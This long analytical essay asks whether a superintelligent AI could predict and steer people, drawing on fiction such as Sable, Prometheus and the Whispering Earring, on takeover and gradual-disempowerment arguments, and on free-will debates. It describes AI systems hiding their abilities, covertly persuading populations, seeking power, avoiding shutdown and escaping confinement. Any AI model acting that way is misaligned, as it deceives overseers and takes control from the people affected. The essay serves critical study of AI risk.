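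Her point about disobedience is a good one. A forecaster has to publish a forecast that will still be true after people react to it. The Machine has an easier task, since only the result has to come out right. Michael Scriven's contrarian always does the opposite of what a forecaster announces, so every public forecast of his actions is false. But a machine that knows about him can make him turn left by announcing that he will turn right. This stops working once he realises what the machine is doing, so it depends on secrecy.

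Asimov is less convincing about what the Machines know. One official tells Byerley that they can't even replace cotton buyers, who judge a bale by its feel, because nobody knows what data to supply. Such a system seems unlikely to be able to manage the careers of individual opponents. Byerley also has no way to tell a Machine that errs on purpose from one that is broken. Calvin admits that she is guessing. She predicts that any attempt to ban the Society will meet constant trouble, but the story ends before Byerley tries.

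Calvin also doesn't know where the Machines are taking humanity. It might be a world of farms or cities, a caste system or anarchy. Byerley calls this horrible, but Calvin says it may be wonderful, since people were always at the mercy of climate, war and economic forces. Her comparison ignores the difference between influence and steering. Unlike bad weather, the Machines can single out the people who object to them.

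### The Outcome Pump

A device can also steer while knowing almost nothing. The Outcome Pump, from Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If its owner asks for heads and flips a coin, the coin comes up heads, because the device has erased every future in which it didn't. The owner can also give each outcome its own chance of a reset. If heads causes a reset 99 percent of the time and tails 1 percent, the odds change from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails. In general, the new probability of an outcome is proportional to

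original probability × (1 − chance of a reset)

The owner uses a wheelchair, and their elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't understand English, so the owner identifies her with a photograph and asks for her to be as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. The device has a Regret Button and almost always resets futures in which the owner presses it, but a burning beam kills the owner before they can press it. If the owner had ruled out explosions, the mother might have fallen from a window and broken her neck.

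The outcome depends on how strongly the device favours greater distances, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that without the device, there is a 1 in 10 chance that a firefighter will carry her 50 metres away and a one-in-a-million chance that an explosion will throw her 100 metres. If the device's chance of keeping a future is proportional to her distance, the rescue is still 50,000 times likelier than the explosion. If that chance grows tenfold with every extra five metres, the explosion becomes 100,000 times likelier than the rescue. The owner's description of the goal is equally bad in both cases, but it kills her only when the device strongly favours distance. Yudkowsky's story needs such a setting, though he never specifies one.

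Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", because a shorter description will leave out something the owner cares about, such as the mother's health, her peace of mind or the family dog. He agrees that a superintelligence would know what the owner meant. In a note added in 2024, he points out that the device isn't an AI, and that he never meant to argue that a superintelligence would fail to understand human values. His argument is about how much information developers would have to put into the machine's aims. A machine could understand the owner's wish perfectly and still aim at something else.

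The device favours any future in which nobody presses the Regret Button, whether because the owner is happy or because the owner is dead. It does so even though it has no wish to survive or to avoid correction.

### The Whispering Earring

In "The Whispering Earring" (2012), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagined a machine without this problem, one that aimed at exactly what its owner wanted. Alexander, who now writes Astral Codex Ten, published the story on an earlier blog under the title *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*.

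The earring whispers advice to whoever wears it. The advice isn't always the best possible, but following it always makes the wearer happier than following their own idea would. At first the earring advises only on major decisions. Later it suggests when to go to bed and what to have for breakfast. Eventually it directs individual muscles in a language of hisses and clicks, which the wearer obeys by reflex. Wearers usually become rich and much loved, with large families. But the priests who prepare their bodies for burial find that the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in thinking, has wasted away. A sage questions the earring for two hours and then recommends locking it in the deepest vault.

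The earring's first advice to every wearer is to take it off. According to the records of 274 wearers, nobody regretted following its advice, and everybody who disobeyed it regretted doing so. Every long-term wearer must have disobeyed that first advice. So if the earring is always right, as Alexander repeats, all those successful people would have been better off without it.

Alexander gave two explanations of the story that are hard to reconcile. When one reader commented that it hardly mattered who was living such a good life, as long as somebody was, Alexander asked whether that reader would swallow a worm that ate the brain, absorbed its goals and then lived the same life, only better. His question suggests that something else has replaced the wearer. But a discussion thread, *The Whispering Earring (Scott Alexander)*, quotes a follow-up in which he wrote that the parable was about the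 dangers of "becoming too powerful yourself". On that reading, the wearer is still there, but getting what they want has become too easy.

### Whether the wearer has lost agency or extended it

By 2026 people had assistants that could do part of the earring's job. In *Sadly, the whispering earring*, Dentosal (2026) describes using Anthropic's model Claude for a couple of months as a diary that answers back. Dentosal finished jobs put off for years and kept up new habits, although spring usually brings a burst of energy anyway. Dentosal calls Claude "a merciful tyrant" and lets it help with getting started on things but not with deciding what to be interested in. Dentosal also thinks it would have been very wrong to let Claude write the post. Dentosal wonders whether the arrangement works like training wheels, or whether self-direction is more like a muscle that weakens without use.

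*Contra the usual interpretation of the whispering earring* (2026) is a reply that defends the earring. It argues that if the wearer's neocortex is gone but the wearer still recognises friends and loves the same family, only the earring could be storing those memories and attachments, so the wearer has moved to better hardware. The essay draws on Greg Egan's stories about a jewel that learns to imitate a person's brain and then replaces it, and on the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that psychological continuity is what matters in survival. It also compares the earring with stimulants for attention deficit disorder, which help people do what they already wanted to do. In response to concern about the earring controlling the wearer's muscles, it points out that nobody consciously works out the contractions needed to pronounce a word. On this view, the earring's first warning looks like honest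 disclosure to people who might consider the process a kind of death.

Readers objected that the jewel does what the brain would have done, whereas the earring does something better and therefore different. One reader said that if the chess champion Magnus Carlsen copied Stockfish's moves, he would win more games but play less chess. Another said that a scientist can understand and predict an ant without the ant living inside the scientist. A reader of Dentosal's post added that the earring has a reason to keep the wearer in character only as long as that makes the wearer happiest. By the time the earring controls every muscle, the wearer might not notice a change.

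The defence is right that losing brain tissue doesn't prove the person is gone. But its argument about storage shows only that the earring holds a detailed model of the wearer. A skilled con artist also needs a good model of the victim, and the victim doesn't survive in it. The comparison with stimulants fails too, because someone who takes them still weighs up options and can judge on a day without the drug whether it has helped. A long-term wearer can do neither. Even if the person survives in some form, only the earring can still reconsider what that person should want, and being able to reconsider one's own wants is a large part of what people mean by agency.

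Readers of the original story in 2012 had already proposed versions that make the question harder. One reader would wear the earring only a day or two a week, and take it off for a month if it ever gave advice with no plausible reason behind it. Another imagined glasses that make good choices attractive, so that salad tastes wonderful and swindlers look like swindlers, with a knob that sets the strength from 0 to 1. The wearer still makes every choice, so it is much harder to say what they have lost. The reader who proposed the glasses thought Alexander's earring was too easy to refuse because its wearers' brains waste away, and that seems right.

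A third reader pointed out that the story works only if no wearer's happiness depends much on doing their own thinking. Some people want to solve a sudoku themselves, and giving them the answer would spoil it. An earring that served such people well would often stay silent.

### A takeover through business and media

The earring acts through one person at a time, but the AI in the opening story of the physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) reaches everyone. The magazine Nautilus reprinted the story as *The Last Invention of Man*. The Omega Team, a secretive group inside a technology company, builds an AI called Prometheus and keeps it off the internet. Prometheus spends a Friday redesigning itself, and by that night it is doing online piecework that brings in more than $2 for every $1 spent on computing. The team doubles its money every eight hours until it is earning $1 million a day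 and can't earn more without attracting attention. It then sells animated films that Prometheus makes, and within three months they bring in over $100 million a day.

The team uses the money to gain political power. It hires engineers to build Prometheus's inventions and hides its ownership of the resulting companies behind intermediaries. It launches free news channels, with a separate one for each side in divided countries, and spends about two years earning viewers' trust before trying to change their minds. The channels then calm old conflicts and promote seven slogans, including democracy, tax cuts and free trade, which together weaken governments. The companies also pay people who have lost their jobs to work on community projects. The poorest half of humanity had earned only about 4 percent of the world's income, so the team can win their loyalty with a modest share of its profits.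 Parties that support the slogans win elections, and an alliance of the companies gradually becomes a world government.

The public notices almost all of the changes but not who is responsible for them. Commentators discuss the slogans, investment firms find that their trading programs have stopped working, and displaced executives complain. Each change has an ordinary explanation, and the people who resist can't agree on what to demand.

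Tegmark gives the Omega Team plausible methods. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the effect of a single conversation wore off. The Omega Team persuades people continuously for years and also gives them jobs, which influence them for as long as they are paid. Nobody has tested how much years of such persuasion would add. The secrecy is harder to believe. Spies, tax inspectors, journalists, rival laboratories and former employees would all have to miss the same connection, and every competitor's AI would have to be far worse.

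Prometheus is an oracle and never steers anyone itself. The team decides what to do with its answers. They fear that it might escape, but the plot never depends on its goals. The story is about a few people who gain control of the world with a machine's advice, and the extract ends with the question of what they plan to do with that control.

### Sable

The AI Sable, by contrast, serves no one. An invented company named Galvanic trains it in the middle part of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It*, notes to a video about the book, quotes Sable's main features. Sable has a long-term memory and reasons mostly in strings of numbers instead of words. It runs on 200,000 processors that share what they learn, like a single mind. In sixteen hours it produces over a trillion such strings. If each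 were worth only one English word, a person would need about 14,000 years to think them all.

Sable has aims that nobody intended, and it hides its abilities. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but that would attract more attention than it wants. Later Sable makes a version of itself that specialises in biomedicine, and a global pandemic follows. According to *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*, the story ends with institutions giving the AI more and more computing power in the hope of treating cancers. The AI uses that power to build robots that replace human workers, and finally it improves itself and devours the Earth.

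Sable kills enormous numbers of people, so it does use force to steer them. But the institutions hand over their computers without being forced to, because they need cures and Sable seems the most likely source.

The plot depends on Sable having no equally capable rival. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, Yudkowsky and Soares defend this by noting that ChatGPT and the Go program AlphaGo had almost no equals when they came out. They add that a small difference can be decisive, as in a nuclear reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads to 0.98 new ones but explodes if each leads to 1.02. After 1,000 rounds, the weaker reaction has shrunk to about two billionths of its starting size and the stronger one has grown 400 million-fold.

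That comparison helps only if AI has a similar threshold and one company crosses it well before the others. ChatGPT's lead doesn't show this, because it had serious competitors within months. A commenter on *Contra Collier on IABIED* makes the related objection that the book's argument needs some radical jump in ability. Without one, the commenter finds it perhaps plausible but far from certain.

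AI in Context changed several features of Sable for its video. This version reasons in words and runs as many separate copies, which makes it more like today's language models. The plot still works, so it doesn't depend on the unusual design that Yudkowsky and Soares gave Sable.

### The five machines compared

| Machine | What it knows | What it acts through | What it aims at | What people notice |
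|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Machines | Economic data and managers' habits | Instructions to industry | Humanity's good, as they judge it | Small errors with innocent explanations |
| Outcome Pump | Only what its sensors record | Any possible accident | A measurement its owner chose | The result, too late |
| Earring | What will make the wearer happiest | The wearer's body | The wearer's happiness | Success in life, and brain damage after death |
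| Prometheus | Much of the web and people's tastes | Its makers' companies and channels | Whatever its makers ask for | The changes, but not who is behind them |
| Sable | Science and AI beyond human level | Computers, biology and robots | Ends that nobody chose | The disaster, but not its cause |

In these stories, more knowledge doesn't mean more power. The device that knows least can bring about almost anything physically possible, while the earring, which knows its wearer perfectly, ends up in a vault because one man recommended it. The earring is also the only one of the five that advises people to stop using it.

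### Whether anyone can write such a story

Vernor Vinge's idea of the singularity implies that all these authors attempted something impossible. In his 1993 essay he wrote that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They used to set their wildest inventions millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future. An author has to think of a character's plans to write them, and no author can think of the plans of a far more intelligent character, so Sable's actions, for example, are limited to those Yudkowsky and Soares could think of.

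*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that the story makes Sable's expansion especially slow and easy to follow because a faster course of events would have felt less plausible to readers. It describes the faster course as entirely possible.

The best reply to Vinge is that people can predict Stockfish will win without knowing its moves. They can also predict some general features of a world with a superintelligence in it. Whatever a machine is trying to do over many years, it will usually do better if nobody switches it off and if it has more computing power. It would also have limits, such as being unable to forecast next summer's storms day by day and having to wait for a town council to vote. Vinge himself made this kind of prediction in the same essay. He argued that people couldn't safely confine a mind that thought a million times faster than they did, because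 it would eventually come up with helpful advice that also set it free, though he didn't know what that advice would be.

So the wall hides the details more than the outline, but predicting even the outline requires knowing roughly the machine's goals. The Machines and Sable protect themselves because their goals require them to keep working. The earring's goal is the wearer's good, and it begins by advising the wearer to take it off.

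### What a story can establish

A story can refute the claim that something could never happen. Someone who thinks that an AI confined to answering questions couldn't help anyone take over the world has to find the step in Tegmark's plot that would fail. Someone who thinks people could always escape a machine's guidance by disobeying has to answer Susan Calvin's argument. The machine in the story doesn't always have to be one that anyone could build. The Outcome Pump needs a time machine, but the flaw in its owner's request would be the same if an ordinary computer carried it out. Philosophers reason in the same way about Newcomb's predictor, an imaginary being that forecasts people's choices almost without error.

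Changing one detail can also show which assumption a conclusion rests on. The glasses give the earring's good advice without causing brain damage, which removes much of the horror. Sometimes changing the facts makes no difference, because people disagree about values. Readers of the Earring can accept every fact in the story and still disagree about whether to put the earring on.

Stories are a poor guide to probability. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Part II* that the Sable scenario "isn't a prediction", and warn readers not to fixate on one narrative, since each choice they made may seem plausible in isolation. If a plot has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole plot has about an 11 percent chance of happening. Yet readers tend to find a story more likely as it gains detail. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel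 Kahneman reported that professional forecasters thought a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was more likely than the break alone. The invasion made a better story, but adding an event to a forecast can never make it more probable.

But a story with an improbable plot can have a probable ending, just as Stockfish will probably win a chess game even though any particular sequence of moves is unlikely. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident about how things would end, but not about how events would get there. The book's online supplement calls the story's ending their "actual best guess" given what is physically possible. The story itself isn't evidence for that ending, so their confidence has to rest on arguments about the goals and power AI systems will have.

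It also makes their position hard to test, because if a critic shows that one route is blocked, a defender can always suggest another. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists a critique by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu titled "Unfalsifiable stories of doom". Researchers can still test the steps that many routes share. Sable's plot, for example, needs an AI that hides what it can do and a developer that stays well ahead of its rivals, and researchers can look for both before any superintelligence exists.

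## Whether this power would amount to control of humanity

A machine that predicts and steers people very well would not automatically control humanity. Anyone who thinks it would has to accept five premises:

1. Prediction and steering can far exceed the human level in the matters that decide human affairs.
2. A system with that advantage would have enough access to the world to act on it.
3. The system, or whoever directs it, would use the advantage.
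4. No rival system, institution or public reaction would offset it.
5. The system's gain in power would be humanity's loss of control.

The argument covers both a future in which a machine pursues its own goals and one in which a few people rule through a machine that obeys them. People might also gradually lose control to many ordinary AI systems without anyone planning it, which would require much weaker assumptions than the five premises.

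### Whether people are already near the ceiling

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against the first two premises in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to have enormous effects, but over decades and with people in charge. They focus less on intelligence than on power, the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better tools. In their view AI is another tool, so an AI should be compared with people who also have AI.

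Narayanan and Kapoor expect few real-world tasks to resemble chess, where a machine's speed lets it far outperform people. They think trained people are already close to the limit in both forecasting and persuading others to act against their own interests, so they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better at either.

Neither prediction has clearly failed. Bots now match expert forecasters but have not clearly surpassed them. AI has beaten champion debaters at changing opinions and has persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to a similar test with a £20 bonus. People often give to charity anyway, so such a test is weak evidence of whether an AI could persuade them to do something dangerous.

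Scott Alexander replied that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so it would be odd if they had reached the maximum possible accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they never meant that the limit was biological. They say better polls and training improve human forecasts, and people can use AI tools too.

But if "people" in this answer means people with AI, they keep up only while they have an AI that works for them and is about as good as the best. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that in chess, a human partner can hardly do better than copy the machine. Someone who copied an AI's political forecasts would be just as accurate as the AI, but the AI would be doing the thinking.

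Narayanan and Kapoor specifically propose that people are near the limit in forecasting and persuasion, and they think the same is true in many other areas. The fictional AIs Prometheus and Sable relied heavily on science and technology, which a limit on election forecasts doesn't restrict. Premise 1 is doubtful if it means that an AI would have near-perfect foresight about people, but much more plausible if it means that an AI running as many copies at once would be better than people at research, business and hacking.

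### From ability to access

A new ability changes nothing until people use it outside the laboratory, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this usually takes decades. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little effect on measured productivity. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole factories around production lines.

Adoption can be even slower where mistakes are dangerous. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but then missed two-thirds of cases. Its predictions were partly based on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

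Some learning also has to happen in the real world. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but developers of driverless cars needed over two decades, because they couldn't let the cars learn by crashing. Testing drugs or economic policies means experimenting on people, and societies limit how fast anyone may do that. Because these limits are external, a superintelligent AI could not remove them by improving its own design.

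*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the opposing view, that a very capable system could solve its own deployment problems by adapting to each organisation and learning on the job, as a clever new employee does, so the organisation would not need to restructure to use it.

Slow institutions would also hold back the people trying to respond. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine a century of technological progress happening in ten years. At that speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. They compare this to living through an ordinary century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, because people wouldn't speed up.

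Events since 2025 mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) cite the journalist Derek Thompson's summary of the American figures. Economic growth had been average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and pay were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. The pattern is the same in software. Narayanan writes in a Substack note that AI now produces nearly all the code at many companies, but that they release software only moderately faster and still need engineers.

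But premise 2 is about access, and the software example suggests that AI can be given access quickly. Many companies handed nearly all their coding to AI within about a year, before it was clear how much their customers would gain. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that an attacker using AI doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt it. The danger then depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect jobs to change slowly, but it offers little protection against a system that already has access or breaks in.

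### Whether anyone would use the advantage

A system might be able to dominate people but have no desire to. *Why They Disagree* (2025) attributes this objection to Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on AI. LeCun thinks that the desire to dominate is built into social species such as humans, and that developers have good reason to make AI submissive and no significant reason to give it that desire.

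The usual argument is that a machine could seek power without wanting it for its own sake. *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) explains that power here means whatever helps with a wide range of goals, such as money or computers, so a machine with almost any goal has some reason to acquire it.

How much power an AI would seek depends on its goal. A system that has to advise on one share purchase within the next minute has no use for a fortune, but one that has to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, could always use more. Bales calls the second kind of goal broadly scoped and considers it an open question whether AI systems will have such goals. Training might also teach them to avoid certain means, whatever their goal. Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because people will take steps to prevent it.

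LeCun's objection doesn't apply when people direct the machine, since people already have the desire he describes. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) quotes US President Donald Trump telling the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Premise 3 therefore seems fairly secure for human rulers but unsettled for machines.

### Rivals and resistance

LeCun also expects everyone to have an AI assistant at least as smart as any AI that tries to persuade them. The assistant would block manipulation the way a spam filter blocks junk mail. Kapoor and Narayanan write that rivals, especially states, can match the most advanced AI within months. Bales adds that even a weaker AI could help humans narrow the gap with a superintelligent one, and that people might ally with some AI systems against others.

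A lead of a few months might still be decisive if AI took over the research that improves AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine. According to the doctrine, whoever automates this research first pulls further ahead until they can disarm everyone else with little loss to themselves.

Suppose a rival is always three months behind. The leader is ahead by a factor of about 1.2 if AI ability doubles every year, and by a factor of 8 if it doubles every month. (These numbers are invented, and there is no agreed unit for ability.) The leader would still have to turn that advantage into working weapons, which takes time because it requires factories and tests.

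Premise 4 therefore depends heavily on whether AI research can run without people. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their view would hold even if AI learned to improve itself. In July 2026 Narayanan said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that it holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improvement. In the Substack note, he explains that people stay in control because they still do the work that connects one task to the next, and that a fully closed loop could end this. This exception matters because the dominance doctrine predicts a closed loop. Anthropic's chart of its own AI development still put the most autonomous level of work at 0 percent. The 2025 essay also leaves out military AI, where falling behind a rival would be most dangerous.

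Competition between AI systems could stop any one of them from ruling, but people might still not be in charge. They might have little to offer as allies, and the systems might cooperate more easily with each other than with people.

The public could resist too. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the expectation of superintelligence could disrupt society enough to redirect its development or stop it before anyone builds one, which would make the prediction self-defeating. Jedlička notes that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier workers. American screenwriters, for example, went on strike in 2023 and demanded protection from AI.

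The historical examples are less encouraging. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, had little lasting effect. Jedlička also concedes that a sufficiently advanced AI might foresee unrest or even provoke it. So public resistance is a better safeguard before such a system exists than afterwards.

### Whether AI's gain is humanity's loss

Even if the first four premises are true, premise 5 needs its own argument. Bales shows that one side's gain in power isn't always the other's loss by distinguishing power over people from power to do things. Power over people is the ability to get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't, and illegitimate power of this kind always comes at someone's expense. Power to do things can increase for both sides. If a researcher finds a cure for cancer, the researcher gets rich and the patients get well, so both can do more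 than before. The standard argument that AI would seek power concerns power to do things, so it doesn't by itself show that humanity would lose power.

Bales distinguishes three losses that might follow. Domination means AI holds illegitimate power over people, for instance because nothing makes it respond to their interests. Incapacitation means people can no longer build decent lives, with food, shelter and friends. Disenfranchisement means humanity no longer influences the course of civilisation.

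A machine might seek power over people to use their labour, or to stop them from switching it off or building a competitor. These motives make sense only if its abilities fall in what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone", where it is strong enough to overpower people but not so strong that it has no use for their work and they pose no threat to it. Even a machine in this zone might do better by paying people than by forcing them. Countries often trade with their neighbours instead of invading them, since war is expensive even for the winner.

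A machine could also harm people without giving anyone orders, by taking the land, energy and materials they need. In Yudkowsky's extreme version of this worry, the machine could use the atoms in human bodies for something else. However powerful the machine is, it would take that much only if it had a very broad goal.

Disenfranchisement could even leave people comfortable. In one of Bales's cases, people keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. People run the Earth as they like, so no machine controls them, but they have lost almost all their influence over the future. It is therefore easier to argue that humanity would lose control than that something else would control humanity.

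Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if machines become vastly more capable than people and pursue boundless goals. The arguments that they will do so are still speculative.

### Rule by a few people

Making a superintelligence obedient would address the danger that it pursues its own ends, but not the question of who gives it orders. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the resulting danger human takeover. The dominance doctrine assumes such obedience, because the winner must keep control of the machine to rule through it.

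Rulers have always needed other people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states depend on their citizens for work, taxes and military service, and that even autocrats need some popular support. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but a ruler whose army and civil service consisted of obedient machines would no longer face that risk.

By Bales's definition, such a ruler wouldn't disenfranchise humanity, because even one dictator's whims count as human influence. But almost every person would have lost their influence. Whether premise 5 holds here depends on whether "humanity" means the species or the people in it.

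This outcome doesn't require a machine with strange goals, so in that respect it is more plausible than a machine takeover. Premise 4 is the weakest part of the argument, because other states and the would-be rulers' own colleagues would have strong reasons to stop them while they still could. Amadori and colleagues add that a state that won the race might not remain stable.

### A handover that nobody chose

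Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could also lose control without any takeover. In their view, economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today because people influence them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human labour. For over a century, about 60 percent of American GDP has gone to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because the buyer earns a living too.

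If AI does the work better and more cheaply than people, the economy and the state no longer need people, and people's deliberate influence over them also weakens. Companies that insist on close human supervision lose business to companies that don't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. As the companies get richer, they can shape laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse.

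In this account, competition between companies and states would cause humanity to lose control, without anyone else necessarily gaining it. The AI systems don't have to seek power, disobey their owners or be superintelligent, so the argument doesn't need premises 1 and 3.

The loss could be relative or absolute. In a relative loss, the economy might grow tenfold while consumers' spending only doubles. People would be twice as rich, but their share of the economy would fall from 70 percent to 14, and most production would serve something other than their wishes. In an absolute loss, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy until people couldn't afford necessities.

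Jedlička objects that this account includes only feedback that makes matters worse, as if people would do nothing to stop it. Past technological upheavals have led to organised resistance and open conflict. The United States, the European Union and China also have very different institutions, so they are unlikely to reach the same condition together. Kulveit and colleagues, however, expect the loss to be global and permanent.

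This objection is strong against the idea of a smooth, worldwide slide but weaker against the pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe. They argue that people wouldn't stop the process because they would be losing the means to do so. A strike, for example, works only while the employer needs the strikers. Different institutions help only if countries that keep people in charge can compete with countries that don't. The relative version might also provoke little resistance, since people who are twice as rich as before have less reason to revolt.

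Jedlička grants that the gradual path could continue for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the order it attacked. Much would then depend on when people resisted. They have the most leverage while they still do most of the work, but at that stage they also have the least evidence that they are losing control.

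## Whether a person who is predicted and steered acts freely

Someone with no influence over the future of civilisation may still decide freely how to spend the day. A superintelligence could threaten this everyday freedom by predicting what people will do, by making them believe that it has predicted them, or by steering them. It could do any of these without the others. For example, a system could forecast everyone's choices without steering anyone if it never revealed the forecasts, and even a machine that predicts nothing can change what people do if they think it can predict them.

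Philosophers disagree about what freedom is. Libertarians about free will hold that an act is free only if earlier causes didn't settle it. Compatibilists hold that people act freely when they do what they want for their own reasons, even if earlier causes settled what they would want.

### The argument from perfect foreknowledge

Philosophers studied the threat from prediction long before computers existed, because many of them believed in a God who knows the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* (2004) sets out the problem with a phone call. Suppose that a phone will ring at nine tomorrow and that Maria will answer it. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

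1. Yesterday, a being that cannot be mistaken believed that Maria would answer.
2. Nobody can now do anything about the past, so nobody can do anything about the fact that the being believed this.
3. Because the being cannot be mistaken, its belief guarantees that Maria will answer.
4. If nobody can do anything about one fact, and that fact guarantees another, nobody can do anything about the other fact either.
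5. So Maria cannot do anything except answer.
6. People who cannot do otherwise do not act freely, so Maria will not answer freely.

Philosophers generally agree that the conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to say which premise is false.

The argument that God's foreknowledge rules out free action requires a being that cannot be wrong, not just one that happens to be right. A friend may correctly predict, from good evidence, that Maria will answer her phone, but she could still have let it ring and proved the friend wrong. A superintelligence could also be wrong, because its data about people would be imperfect, and even an outcome it gave a 99.99 percent probability might not happen. So even if the argument works for God, it doesn't apply to a machine.

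A related worry is that a machine might be almost always right about Maria because earlier causes settle everything she does. Those causes would threaten libertarian freedom, but they would threaten it just as much if nobody had built the machine. High accuracy also isn't strong evidence that such causes exist. Anyone can predict that a loving parent won't sell her child tomorrow, and few people would call her less free than a parent who might.

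Accuracy is a poor measure of lost freedom. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, suggest a test by which a system pre-empts people's agency once it predicts their future choices accurately enough, for example, more than 30 percent of the time. That figure means little without the number of options, since a coin toss correctly predicts about half of all yes-or-no choices.

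### What a silent prediction leaves alone

In the sixth century the philosopher Boethius replied that God didn't believe anything yesterday, because God is outside time and sees the whole of history at once. He added that seeing something happen doesn't make it happen. *Eternity and Vision in Boethius* quotes a passage in which God's knowledge "does not change the nature and property of things". The summary in the Standard Ebooks edition of *The Consolation of Philosophy* distinguishes absolute necessity from necessity that is conditional on knowledge. If you see a man walking, he must be walking, or you couldn't see it, but it doesn't follow that he had to go for a walk.

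The part of Boethius's reply about being outside time doesn't apply to a machine, because its forecast would exist before the person acted. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen raised a similar problem for Boethius. Even a timeless God could leave a stone slab in the world, carved before a certain day, saying that van Inwagen will answer the phone at nine that day. But Boethius's point that seeing an act doesn't force it to happen still applies to any predictor that only watches.

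The argument doesn't trouble most compatibilists. Many take "Maria could have done otherwise" to mean that she would have let the phone ring if she had wanted to. That remains true even if someone foresaw that she wouldn't want to.

In 1969 Harry Frankfurt attacked the claim that people act freely only if they could have done otherwise. In a typical version of his example, a surgeon named Black wants Smith dead and knows that Jones hates Smith. Black secretly puts a device in Jones's brain that will make her decide to kill Smith if she is about to decide against it. Jones decides to kill Smith without any help, so the device never activates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who discuss such cases think that Jones acts freely, but they disagree about whether she could have done otherwise. Some say she could at least have begun to decide against the murder,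 which would have set off the device.

Frankfurt noted that if you take Black's device out of the story, Jones does the same thing for the same reasons. Some philosophers, following Augustine, make the same point about foreknowledge. We can use this as a test for machines. If a system only forecasts Maria's choices, removing it changes neither what she does nor why. By this test, prediction alone leaves her as free as before.

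### Believing that a machine has predicted you

The result is different once people believe that something has predicted what they will do. Researchers have studied this with a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the usual version, an open box contains $1,000 and a closed box contains either $1 million or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor that is almost always right has already put the million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and has left it empty if it predicted that you would take both.

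Causal reasoning favours taking both boxes, because your choice can't change whether the million is in the closed box, and taking both always gets you $1,000 more. Evidential reasoning favours taking only the closed box, because your choice is evidence of what the predictor foresaw. People who take only that box almost always become millionaires, and people who take both almost never do.

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,305 people. In the versions played for money, Box A always held $1 and Box B held $3 or nothing. The researchers told some participants that an AI had predicted their choice and others that a random device had decided what went into Box B. A third experiment used imaginary situations, such as a job search, and compared an AI predictor with no predictor.

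| Experiment | Gave up the sure reward, no AI | Gave up the sure reward, AI predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people, for money | 26% | 41% |
| 601 people, for money, no prior contact with the device or AI | 15.3% | 45% |
| Same experiment, after trying the device or chatting with the AI | 15.3% | 42% |
| 303 people, imaginary situations | 10.6% | 26.7% |

Across the two money experiments in the table, the supposed AI predictor multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39. The odds are the number of people who gave it up divided by the number who didn't. In the 200-person experiment, they were 41 to 59 with the AI and 26 to 74 without it. No AI had actually predicted anything. In the 200-person experiment, the program always put $3 in Box B, so everyone who took only that box got $3 instead of $4.

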